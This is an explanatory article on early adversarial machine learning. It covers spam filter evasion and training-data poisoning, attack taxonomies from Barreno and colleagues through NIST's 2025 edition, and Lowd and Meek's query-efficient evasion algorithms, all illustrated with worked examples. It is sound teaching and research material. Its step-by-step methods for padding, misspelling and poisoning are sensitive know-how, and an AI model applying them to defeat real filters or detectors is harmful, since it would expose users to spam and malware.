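# Early attacks on machine learning classifiers: what was known around 2010 and how it was established

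## How a classifier works and why an attacker can exploit it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning programs when some of their inputs or training data come from a person who wants them to fail. The subject took shape in the early 2000s, largely around email. Programmers had begun to fight spam with filters that learned from examples, and spammers could earn money by getting past them. Researchers showed that spammers could do this by rewriting their messages, and that an attacker could also corrupt the examples a filter learned from. They then found the same weaknesses in programs that detect network intrusions and computer worms.

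A learning spam filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to a class, here spam or legitimate mail (which filter researchers call ham). The older approach was to write rules by hand. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an essay that did much to popularise learning filters, reported that one rule looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months on such rules and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and that stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) had already pointed out that somebody has to retune the rules whenever junk mail changes. Users don't have to do this if the filter learns from new mail.

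### From labelled mail to a score

Sahami and colleagues turned each message into a list of yes-or-no answers, most of them about whether the message contained a particular word. Each measured property is called a feature. Other features included whether the sender's address ended in ".edu" and whether the message had an attachment. They discarded words that occurred fewer than three times and kept the 500 features most informative about a message's class. Such a list does not record the order of the words or their meaning.

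Training estimates how strongly each feature points to one class or the other, using messages that people have already sorted. Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. With its full set of features, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail, although the test contained fairly little legitimate mail.

Their method, naive Bayes, was the one that most early spam filters adopted. It is "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent of one another once the class is given. That is false ("cheap" and "pills" tend to turn up together), but it allows the filter to multiply the evidence of separate words. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), set out:

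score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The first term in the sum reflects how much of all mail is spam. Each later term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold.

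A linear classifier adds up a weight for each feature and compares the sum with a threshold. Lowd and Meek also studied a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form but uses a different training procedure to choose the weights. Graham's filter was similar, but it used only the fifteen most informative words in a message and blocked the message if the probability of spam calculated from those words together was above 0.9.

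### A filter with five words

Suppose a filter has a constant of −1 and weights of +2 for "cheap", +3 for "pills", −1.5 for "meeting", −2 for "thesis" and −1 for "agenda". The constant is the first term of the formula minus the threshold, so the filter marks a message as spam if its score is above 0. Words outside the list don't affect the score.

| Message contains | Sum | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
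| cheap, pills | 2 + 3 − 1 | 4 | spam |
| cheap, pills, meeting | 4 − 1.5 | 2.5 | spam |
| cheap, pills, meeting, thesis | 2.5 − 2 | 0.5 | spam |
| cheap, pills, meeting, thesis, agenda | 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 | legitimate |

The last message still advertises cheap pills, as a human reader would see at once. The filter lets it pass because its score is a sum, so enough harmless words can outweigh any fixed number of suspicious ones. A spammer could also write "ch3ap p1lls". Neither spelling is on the list, so the score is just the constant, −1, and that message passes too. Both tricks are forms of evasion, which means changing an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it, without changing the classifier itself.

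One spam got through Graham's filter because twelve of its fifteen most indicative words happened to suggest legitimate mail, including "perl", "python" and the name of a friend. A spammer who knew which words to add could do this deliberately. Lowd and Meek later measured how many added words real filters could withstand, and the filters did poorly.

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful input let through, like the padded advertisement above. A false positive is a harmless input blocked. In the example, a friend's message about a "cheap" flight scores 2 − 1 = 1 and goes to the spam folder. Graham thought that for most users losing a legitimate message was ten times worse than receiving a spam. To avoid such losses, Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if their filter put the probability of junk above 99.9%.

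Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a filter adjusted to block less legitimate mail is easier for a spammer to evade. If the constant in the example changes from −1 to −2.5, the friend's message gets through with a score of −0.5. But "cheap pills" then scores only 2.5, and the spammer needs just two extra words, "thesis" and "agenda", to bring it below zero. Lowd and Meek found the same effect in their experiments. They had set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade.

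### Spoiling the filter through its training mail

The filter learns its weights from labelled mail, some of which comes from spammers. Suppose the five-word filter learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. "Agenda" occurred in 10 of the spam messages and 27 of the legitimate ones, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 10/27, or about −1. "Meeting" occurred in 10 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones, so its weight is about −1.5. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that all contain both words. The recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the filter retrains.

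Both words now occur in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10%. The weight of "agenda" rises to about +1.3 and that of "meeting" to about +0.8. An honest email with the words "meeting agenda" used to score −3.5. It now scores about 1.2, and the filter blocks it. The attacker needed less than 5% of the training mail, and nobody labelled a single message wrongly. (The numbers are invented and the calculation leaves out refinements of real filters, but the mechanism is the real one.)

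Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the learned classifier makes mistakes. Evasion gets the attacker's own altered messages through, whereas poisoning changes the classifier and so can also cause it to mishandle mail that the attacker never touched. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks along three axes, one of which separates poisoning from evasion.

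Attackers can also use poisoning to get spam through, although this is trickier. They must put the words of a future advertisement in messages that people will accept as legitimate. Barreno and colleagues gave the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", rewritten as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The second text sounds like friendly advice, but a filter that records only which words are present cannot distinguish it from the first. Training the filter on the advice as legitimate mail therefore makes the pitch look legitimate too. They added that the filter must retrain before the campaign starts, and that a word as strongly tied to spam as "Viagra" would be harder to make look legitimate in this way. Often the attacker also cannot control the labels, for example when people carefully check the training data by hand.

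The anti-spam trade did not always distinguish evasion from poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses padding spam with random or common words under the heading of poisoning, alongside work on filters that had learned from doctored mail. Padding can help a message evade the filter when it arrives, and it may also shift the filter's weights once the message enters the training set.

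### The stationarity assumption

The usual reason for expecting weights learned from last month's mail to work on tomorrow's is the stationarity assumption. Barreno and colleagues state it as the assumption that training data and later inputs come from the same probability distribution. Nobody can count a filter's errors on mail that has not arrived, but if the assumption holds, errors on the training mail can stand in for them. A learning procedure can then look for the classifier that makes the fewest or least costly errors on the training mail, usually with a penalty on complicated classifiers so that the result does not merely memorise its examples.

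Mail changes even when nobody intends any harm. When a student graduates and starts her first job, for example, "thesis" disappears from her inbox and her employer's vocabulary replaces it. Machine learning researchers call such change concept drift. It may make the filter less accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to push messages towards the filter's particular blind spots, and retraining on recent mail usually repairs the damage. Sethi and colleagues (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, observed that most methods for handling drift assume it is benign, whereas an adversary causes drift in order to degrade the system.

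An attacker chooses changes that make the classifier err. In ordinary mail, a pill advertisement that also mentions a meeting, a thesis and an agenda would be so rare that a filter could mislabel every one and still have excellent accuracy. Once a spammer finds that this combination gets through, it can become the most common message of the week. The accuracy measured on past mail was correct, but it gives almost no information about how the filter will perform after that.

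Retraining helps a filter resist evasion but also exposes it to poisoning. Lowd and Meek found it to be the only effective answer to padded spam, because words that spammers overuse soon stop counting as innocent. Graham made a similar point about misspellings, which a retrained filter treats as stronger evidence of spam than the proper word. But each retraining also gives the attacker a chance to write part of the next training set, so a designer who retrains quickly to limit evasion makes poisoning easier. A filter that learns from incoming mail probably can't avoid this dilemma entirely. Researchers have been slow to study the two problems together. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious Android apps on more than ten years of data, still describes the interaction of drift and deliberate attack as insufficiently understood.

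### Why the problem surfaced in security

Spammers gained when a filter misclassified their mail, whereas in most uses of machine learning around 2000 nobody gained much from a wrong answer. Graham estimated that at best 15 in a million recipients responded, but sending cost almost nothing, so even a small improvement in delivery was profitable. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, notes that spam detectors were among the first security programs to use machine learning, and gives this as the reason attackers targeted them first.

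Spammers could test the filters they wanted to evade, because anyone can send mail to a filter and anyone with an account behind it can see which messages arrive. Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter, trained by a "delete as spam" button, partly because a spammer would then have to send a test mailing for each small change instead of trying it on a copy at home. Large providers instead pooled their users' judgements. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled, and they noted that some users may mislabel mail maliciously.

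Other detectors took in hostile data even more directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes Autograph, a system that generated rules for blocking worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers). Autograph first looked for machines that scanned the network as an infected machine would, then derived its rules from the traffic those machines sent. Anyone who controlled such a machine therefore supplied training data. Huang and colleagues also studied a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network, which learned what was normal from past traffic on the assumption that it contained no attacks. They noted that intrusion detection, virus detection and spam filtering all typically relied on periodic retraining, which an adversary could exploit.

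Much of the research came from the University of Washington together with Microsoft Research, the University of California at Berkeley, the University of Cagliari in Italy, and the University of Tübingen in Germany. The groups overlapped. Blaine Nelson, for example, had moved from Berkeley to Tübingen by 2011. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004. In a 2008 call for papers, Laskov still described the behaviour of learning systems facing adversaries as "currently not well understood".

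### What counts as evidence

Some of these groups' results are mathematical. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how an attacker who can only send test inputs might learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it, and gave efficient algorithms for doing so. A proof of this sort covers every classifier of the stated kind, but only under its assumptions about what the attacker can see and how undesirable each change to a message is to the attacker. Lowd and Meek criticised earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

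In laboratory experiments, researchers run a real learning program on real data. Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely known open-source filter, unusable. The experiment establishes that the learning method fails under those conditions, but not whether a spammer could get that 1% into somebody's training set or would want to. Nelson and colleagues also pointed out that some filters, including SpamAssassin, use a learned classifier as only one of several components, so a result about the classifier may not apply to the whole filter.

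Tests of products in use can settle that last doubt, since the attack has to get past everything the vendor has installed. But they are harder to interpret, because an outsider seldom knows which component failed or what data the vendor trained on, and the next update may change the result.

Only observing real attackers gives direct evidence of what they do. According to Huang and colleagues, the known attacks on deployed spam filters were mostly evasion, with spammers disguising suspicious words or adding harmless ones. Such records over-represent attacks that are easy to notice. Anyone can see a padded advertisement in their inbox, but a filter that has slowly learned the wrong weights may be mistaken for one that never worked well.

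## How researchers classified the attacks

By the mid-2000s researchers had published a fair number of attacks on learning systems, most of them specific to one kind of system. A group at Berkeley proposed a general scheme for sorting them in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and Barreno and colleagues developed it in full in 2010. They followed the usual practice in computer security, where an analyst first writes down what a system has to protect and what an attacker could do, and then judges the defences.

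Researchers gave a security classifier two goals. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the classifier protects. False negatives violate it by letting something harmful in, which is what a virus author wants. The availability goal is to stop attackers from disrupting normal use. False positives tend to violate it, and a dishonest merchant might want them so that a network filter treats a competitor's customers as intruders.

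### Eight classes of attack

The scheme has three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, now usually called poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which leave the training data unchanged. The security violation axis separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern any input in a broad class. Two options on each axis give eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues regarded every axis, especially specificity, as a matter of degree.

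Researchers now mostly call exploratory attacks "evasion", although strictly the term covers only exploratory attacks on integrity. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the classes of attack with four stories about a spam filter, each in two versions.

| Class | Scenario | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | The spam foretold | Train the filter to pass one particular advertisement | Train it to pass any one of several variants |
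| Causative availability | The rogue filter | Train the filter to block one legitimate message | Train it to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory integrity | The shifty spammer | Disguise one chosen advertisement | Disguise any advertisement that will get through |
| Exploratory availability | The unwanted reply | Flood one person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes |

The watch advertisement reworded as friendly advice, described earlier, is "the spam foretold". The indiscriminate version is easier for the attacker, who has many variants of the advertisement and needs the filter to miss only one.

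"The rogue filter" works like the poisoning of "meeting" and "agenda" described in the previous section. The attacker has to get his messages into the training set, which Barreno and colleagues thought was realistic in many cases because filters often train on all available mail.

The "shifty spammer" changes headers or replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms. He needs a way to find out whether a message arrived, and he can't disguise it so heavily that it no longer sells anything. An indiscriminate spammer can try many different campaigns to see what gets through, but sending many trial messages may look suspicious.

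In the last scenario, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From:" line of a huge mailing. The victim then receives so many bounce messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints that they can no longer find their real mail. This attack fits the scheme awkwardly because the replies are not spam, so a filter that delivers them has classified them correctly. It would also work just as well on a mail system without machine learning.

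### The attack as a game

Barreno and colleagues also described an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. For a causative attack it runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, for example a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin) with particular settings.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_T for influencing the training data and a procedure A_E for influencing the inputs that arrive later.
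3. A_T produces a distribution of training data, P_T. The training set X is a sample from P_T, and learning gives the classifier f = H(X).
4. A_E, which may make use of X and f, produces a distribution of later inputs, P_E. The evaluation set E is a sample from P_E.
5. The players add up the costs over the evaluation set:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y) for all (x, y) in E

Here x is an input, f(x) is the label the classifier gives it, and y is its true label. C is the defender's cost for that combination. Barreno and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

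In an exploratory attack, P_T is fixed, so there is no A_T and the attacker can choose only A_E. The influence axis therefore determines which choices the attacker has. In either game, the attacker can make P_E differ from P_T, which violates the stationarity assumption.

The other two axes determine the costs. Suppose that after an attack a filter passes 40 of 100 spam messages and blocks 3 of 100 legitimate ones. For an attack on integrity, C might be 1 for each false negative and 0 for everything else, so the total is 40. For an attack on availability, C is 1 for each false positive and 0 for everything else, so the total is 3. If the attacker cares only about a single order sent to a competitor, C is 0 for every other message, and the total is 1 if the filter blocks that order and 0 if it does not.

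A_E is a procedure rather than a fixed batch of messages, so it can include trial and error. The attacker may send queries (inputs sent only to see how the classifier labels them) and use the results to design the real attack. Because the attacker chooses after the defender has committed to H, a defence must work against someone who may know its design. Barreno and colleagues contrasted this with a game that Dalvi and colleagues had analysed in 2004, in which the defender anticipates the attacker's move. They also allowed for repeated play in which both sides remember every earlier round, which is closer to the situation of a filter that retrains every week.

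### Where the published attacks fell

Barreno and colleagues found causative attacks on both integrity and availability in the existing literature. Newsome, Karp and Song had described both kinds in 2006, in attacks on Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise worms that change their appearance. One part of Polygraph looked for features shared by all the known examples of a worm and treated every one as necessary. In the "red herring" attack, the attacker puts the same irrelevant features into all the early copies of the worm, so Polygraph learns to require them. The attacker then leaves those features out of later copies, which Polygraph fails to detect. Another part of Polygraph weighed features roughly as a naive Bayes spam filter does. The attacker could add features of ordinary traffic to the worm, causing the detector to block ordinary traffic.

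Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" on Autograph, the worm-blocking system described earlier, was an attack on availability. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph flags it as suspicious, then sends packets that imitate normal requests to a resource. Autograph then creates a rule that blocks legitimate access to that resource. Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes was also an attack on availability.

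Nearly all the exploratory attacks were on integrity. They included padding spam with innocent words and several ways of making a network intrusion resemble normal activity. Many works are listed under both "targeted" and "indiscriminate" because the same method of disguise can often be used for one chosen message or for any message.

Under exploratory availability, the survey listed only a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with traffic and don't involve learning. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a service but has no control over the training will usually find easier ways than attacking the classifier, though they could imagine exceptions. Some spam filters analysed attached pictures, which took much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could delay or even block other mail by sending many pictures. An attacker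 could also forge intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, and a system that blocks the source of any intrusion would cut that machine off.

### Privacy, and two kinds of tampering

In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy to the list of possible violations. In a privacy attack, the adversary uses the classifier's responses to work out confidential information, such as details about the people whose data trained it. The attack can succeed even if the classifier labels every input correctly, so the cost function in the game above, which depends only on inputs and labels, does not measure this damage.

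They also changed the definition of availability. An availability attack now caused so many false negatives and false positives that the system became effectively unusable. The type of error had mostly distinguished the two violations under the 2010 definitions, but under the newer one a false negative can belong to either, depending on whether the system still works for its legitimate users.

Huang and colleagues distinguished two models of what an attacker can do to data. In the insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of data points but can design each one freely. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the points, but only by a limited amount. Researchers measure an attack's strength by the number of inserted points in the first model and by the total size of the changes in the second.

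Spam fits the insertion model because a spammer can write anything in a message but can get only a limited number of messages into a training set. Each word is either present or absent, so the spammer can't change a single feature by much, but one message can contain thousands of words and influence them all at once.

The backbone traffic detector that Huang and colleagues studied fits the alteration model. Each data point is the traffic volume on 54 network links during one time period. The attacker can't insert an extra period, and other people's traffic is always present, but he can add his own. Adding a large amount on a few links may be enough. Huang and colleagues assumed that he could not delay or discard existing traffic, and the capacity of the links limited how much he could add.

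### How much the attacker knows

The game does not specify how much of X and f the attacker sees. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed stating the attacker's knowledge of five things separately: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier with its weights, and any feedback the classifier gives on queries.

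In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli grouped attacks into three levels by how much the attacker knows. An attacker with perfect knowledge (white-box) knows the whole system. An attacker with limited knowledge (grey-box) typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but lacks the training data and the weights. He can collect similar data, train a surrogate classifier, attack it and hope that the result also works on the real system. An attacker with zero knowledge (black-box) can do little more than send queries. Biggio and Roli thought that name somewhat misleading, because even this attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and must have some idea of whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour, because otherwise the changes he makes may have no effect on it.

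Huang and colleagues started from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because the protection is lost once the secret gets out. They advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Anyone could read the source code of SpamBayes, for instance. Keeping the features secret is also doubtful protection, since many systems use the same standard ones and an attacker can often approximate the rest.

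But the principle doesn't justify assuming that the attacker knows everything. An attacker who knew the algorithm, the features and all the data could reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack. Huang and colleagues warned that assuming this much knowledge may be overly pessimistic. They thought it more reasonable to treat the training data as at least partly secret, because organisations often protect user data for other reasons. Even then, a spammer knows which messages he has sent and roughly which words are common in email.

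Researchers dealt with uncertainty about what attackers know by testing several levels of knowledge. In the traffic study, one attacker knew nothing about current traffic, another saw the volume on the link where he entered the network, and a third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know that much, but Huang and colleagues included the third case to find out how bad the attack could get. A perfect-knowledge test also shows the worst case, but a system that fails it may still be safe from real attackers.

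### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to try out attacks before putting a classifier into service, instead of waiting for real ones and then repairing the damage. They called this a what-if analysis. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, works out the best attack under those assumptions, and builds test data to match. For each class Y, spam or legitimate, the inputs X then follow a mixture:

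p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, attacked) · p(attacked | Y) + p(X | Y, not attacked) · p(not attacked | Y)

The stationarity assumption still holds for inputs the attacker has not touched, so the designer can take those from existing data and needs to simulate only the attacked ones. If a spammer disguises all of his spam and cannot alter anyone else's mail, p(attacked | Y) is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate messages.

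The designer repeats the test with increasingly strong attacks and plots the classifier's performance against attack strength, producing a security evaluation curve. Attack strength could be the number of words a spammer may change in an evasion attack, or the number of messages he injects in a poisoning attack. One classifier may be slightly more accurate than another when there is no attack but lose accuracy much faster as attacks grow stronger, which an ordinary accuracy test would not show.

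For a linear classifier, the best attack is easy to find. The attacker goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first. He disguises each word in his message that counts towards spam and adds each missing word that counts towards legitimate mail, until he has made as many changes as he is allowed. The five-word filter from the previous section gives "cheap pills" a score of 4. Misspelling "pills" removes 3 points and leaves a score of 1, which is still spam. Misspelling "cheap" as well lowers the score to −1, so the message passes after two changes, compared with the three words needed when the attacker only padded the message.

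Biggio and colleagues ran this attack on 20,000 messages from a public email collection, using the earlier half for training and the later half for testing. They compared two types of linear classifier, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They measured performance as, in effect, the average share of spam caught when the filter blocks between 0 and 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, all eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer going by the usual test could have picked any of them. Once the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter, performance fell to zero and every spam message in the test got through.

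This was close to a worst case, because the simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise any word. The experimenters changed the lists of features directly instead of rewriting emails, so nobody checked whether a message with 50 such changes would still work as an advertisement. Each curve also applies only to the attack used to produce it. The method above is optimal for linear classifiers, but for other types the designer may have only a mediocre attack to test with, which will make the classifier look safer than it is.

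### The scheme in its current form

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote a wide-ranging successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They treat predictive systems, including the classifiers discussed here, separately from generative systems, which produce text or images.

| Earlier scheme | NIST, 2025 edition |
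|---|---|
| Causative attack | Training-time attack, or poisoning |
| Exploratory attack | Deployment-time attack; evasion if it violates integrity |
| Integrity, availability, privacy | The same three |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No longer an axis, but "targeted poisoning" is a class of attack |
| What the attacker knows | White-box, grey-box and black-box |
| What data the attacker controls | Six capabilities, including control of the model and of the source code |

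The term "targeted" had meanwhile become ambiguous. In its older sense, it describes which inputs the attacker cares about, but Biggio and Roli complained that some researchers now used it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, such as making a program mistake a detergent bottle for a cup.

Some of the NIST taxonomy's additions can't be expressed in the 2010 game, where the attacker affects only data and the defender always controls H. The taxonomy covers an attacker who changes the learning program's source code or the finished model, perhaps by tampering with a component that the victim gets from a supplier. For generative systems, it also adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

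Other additions fit the old scheme well. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input to make the model err. The red herring attack of 2006 similarly depended on what the attacker put into the early worms and left out of the later ones. In the notation of 2010, both attacks use A_T and A_E together. Vassilev and colleagues' description of backdoors as the only published attacks that need control of both training and test data therefore seems too strong.

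The most interesting addition is probably the energy-latency attack, in which an attacker who can only query a neural network sends inputs that make it use an unusual amount of time or power. This is an exploratory attack on availability, a class for which Barreno and colleagues had found no real example against a learning system. Biggio and Roli still left that cell blank in their 2017 table. The slow picture filter imagined in 2010 works on much the same principle.

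### Using the scheme to look for attacks

A blank cell can therefore point to an attack that nobody has tried. Barreno and colleagues say the taxonomy guided their work on SpamBayes. Other researchers had already studied exploratory attacks on integrity in detail, so the Berkeley group turned to causative attacks on availability.

An attack can fit a category and still be unrealistic for a particular system, depending on who uses it. "The spam foretold" is a coherent causative attack on integrity. But SpamBayes was used mainly by individuals and small organisations filtering their own mail, so Huang and colleagues concluded that integrity attacks of this sort were unrealistic if they required users to label spam as legitimate. Users would hardly do that on purpose, and they are not easy to trick into it. They could more plausibly be tricked into marking a strange but harmless message as spam,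 which was another reason to study availability attacks. Integrity attacks are more realistic against webmail, where some of the people labelling messages may be spammers with their own accounts.

The number of papers in a category does not indicate how often that kind of attack happens. The 2010 survey listed four works under causative availability and five under exploratory integrity, although nearly everything known about real spammers fell under exploratory integrity. Barreno and colleagues chose to focus on causative attacks because they found them more compelling, since these attacks are unique to learning systems and potentially more harmful.

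## Theory of evasion: how many queries an attacker needs

A spammer who queries a filter sees only which messages arrive, not the filter's score or weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries he needs to find the smallest change that gets his message through. They found that the number is manageable for linear classifiers. A classifier that required an astronomically large number could be fairly safe even from a patient attacker.

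### Measuring what a change costs

The attacker starts from the input he would send if there were no classifier. For a spammer this is the email with the best sales pitch. Every departure from it costs him something, which Lowd and Meek expressed as a linear cost function:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢᵃ is the value of feature i in the ideal input, xᵢ is its value in the altered input, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words, so the name has a larger aᵢ. Under a uniform cost, every aᵢ is 1, and the cost of a message is the number of words the spammer has added or disguised.

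The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input the classifier accepts. A set of classifiers is ACRE (adversarial classifier reverse engineering) learnable if some algorithm always finds an accepted input at that cost using polynomially many queries. "Polynomially many" means the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the attacker's examples. If the algorithm only guarantees an accepted input costing at most k times the minimum, the set is ACRE k-learnable.

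Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker knows the features, can query any combination of feature values, and starts with one blocked and one accepted example. He only needs to find an accepted input that differs little from the one he most wants to use, so he doesn't need to know how the classifier labels most inputs.

Some classifiers defeat any such algorithm. For example, a filter with 50 yes-or-no features might accept only two of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations. An attacker who has the less useful one can find the other only by luck or by trying combinations one after another. Such a filter is unrealistic, but it shows that an efficient attack has to exploit some regularity in the classifier.

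### Linear classifiers with continuous features

Suppose a network monitor blocks traffic whenever

3 × (connections per minute) + 1 × (megabytes per minute) > 22

The attacker doesn't know these numbers. He wants 6 connections and 14 megabytes, which the monitor blocks because the score is 32. Each connection he gives up counts as a loss of 4, and each megabyte as a loss of 1. He also knows that the monitor accepts 2 connections and 3 megabytes. Lowd and Meek's algorithm works as follows.

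1. Starting from the blocked example, the attacker changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted example until the label flips. Here it flips at once, since the monitor accepts 2 connections with 14 megabytes (score 20). Connections therefore matter, and more of them look worse. With n features this step takes at most n queries.
2. He keeps 14 megabytes and searches between 2 and 6 connections for the boundary. He tries 4 (blocked), then 3 (blocked), then 2.5 (accepted), halving the remaining gap each time, and closes in on 2.67.
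3. He moves one whole connection to the accepted side of the boundary, to 1.67, and raises the megabytes until the monitor blocks him again. This happens just above 17. Three extra megabytes made up for one connection, so a connection weighs three times as much as a megabyte.
4. He divides each weight by the cost of changing that feature. Connections give 3/4 and megabytes give 1/1, so megabytes are the better buy.
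5. He returns to his ideal input and lowers only the megabytes until the monitor accepts it, at 4 megabytes. This costs him 10. Lowering only the connections would have cost 13.3.

Combining the two changes can't beat making only the better one, because each unit of cost lowers the score more when the attacker changes megabytes than when he changes connections. An attacker can therefore evade a linear classifier with continuous features at the lowest cost by changing only one feature.

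With more features, the attacker repeats step 3 for each of them. Ten halvings divide a gap by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so about 10 queries locate the boundary to within 1 part in 1,000, and 1,000 features take about 10,000 queries. Each additional factor of 1,000 in precision takes only 10 more queries per feature. The attacker also needs some queries to find a blocked value first, which he does by making exponentially larger changes to the feature until the label flips.

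Since the searches never hit the boundary exactly, the guarantee is approximate. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions. The attacker can choose any ε above zero, and as ε shrinks, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

### Linear classifiers with yes-or-no features

A word is either in an email or not, so the spammer can't search for the classifier's boundary by trying values in between. Even finding out whether a word matters can be hard. A word with a tiny weight changes the label only if the other words bring the score almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination amounts to finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek used this to prove that deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. No known method solves every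 NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The spammer doesn't need this knowledge. He starts with the accepted email and treats it as a heavily altered version of his advertisement. He then undoes one alteration at a time, or replaces two with a new one, keeping each change only if the filter still accepts the email. He stops when neither move works.

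A spammer wants to get "cheap pills" past the five-word filter from the first section (constant −1, "cheap" +2, "pills" +3, "meeting" −1.5, "thesis" −2, "agenda" −1). He has an accepted email containing "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda", which differs from his advertisement in five words. He adds "cheap" and then "pills" to this email, and the filter still accepts it at −0.5. Removing any one of the three innocent words would now get it blocked. But he can drop both "meeting" and "agenda" if he misspells "pills", which gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. Without learning any of the weights, he has found an accepted message that differs from his advertisement in only two words, the minimum for this filter.

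The procedure doesn't always reach the minimum, but Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are ACRE 2-learnable under uniform costs. If another accepted message needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would lower the score more than the two weakest changes in the spammer's message combined. The spammer would then have replaced those two changes with that one instead of stopping. The proof does not cover unequal costs, such as when disguising the product's name counts for more than other changes.

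### The test on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this procedure on their naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, which had almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could use only words from one of three English lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 random words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message.

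| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
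| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the minimal cost, and the worst ended 50% above it, well within the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more words with large weights, so a few changes had a larger effect.

These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start because the spammer could not flip the label by swapping words between the bodies of his two messages. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. Lowd and Meek thought he could usually fix this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

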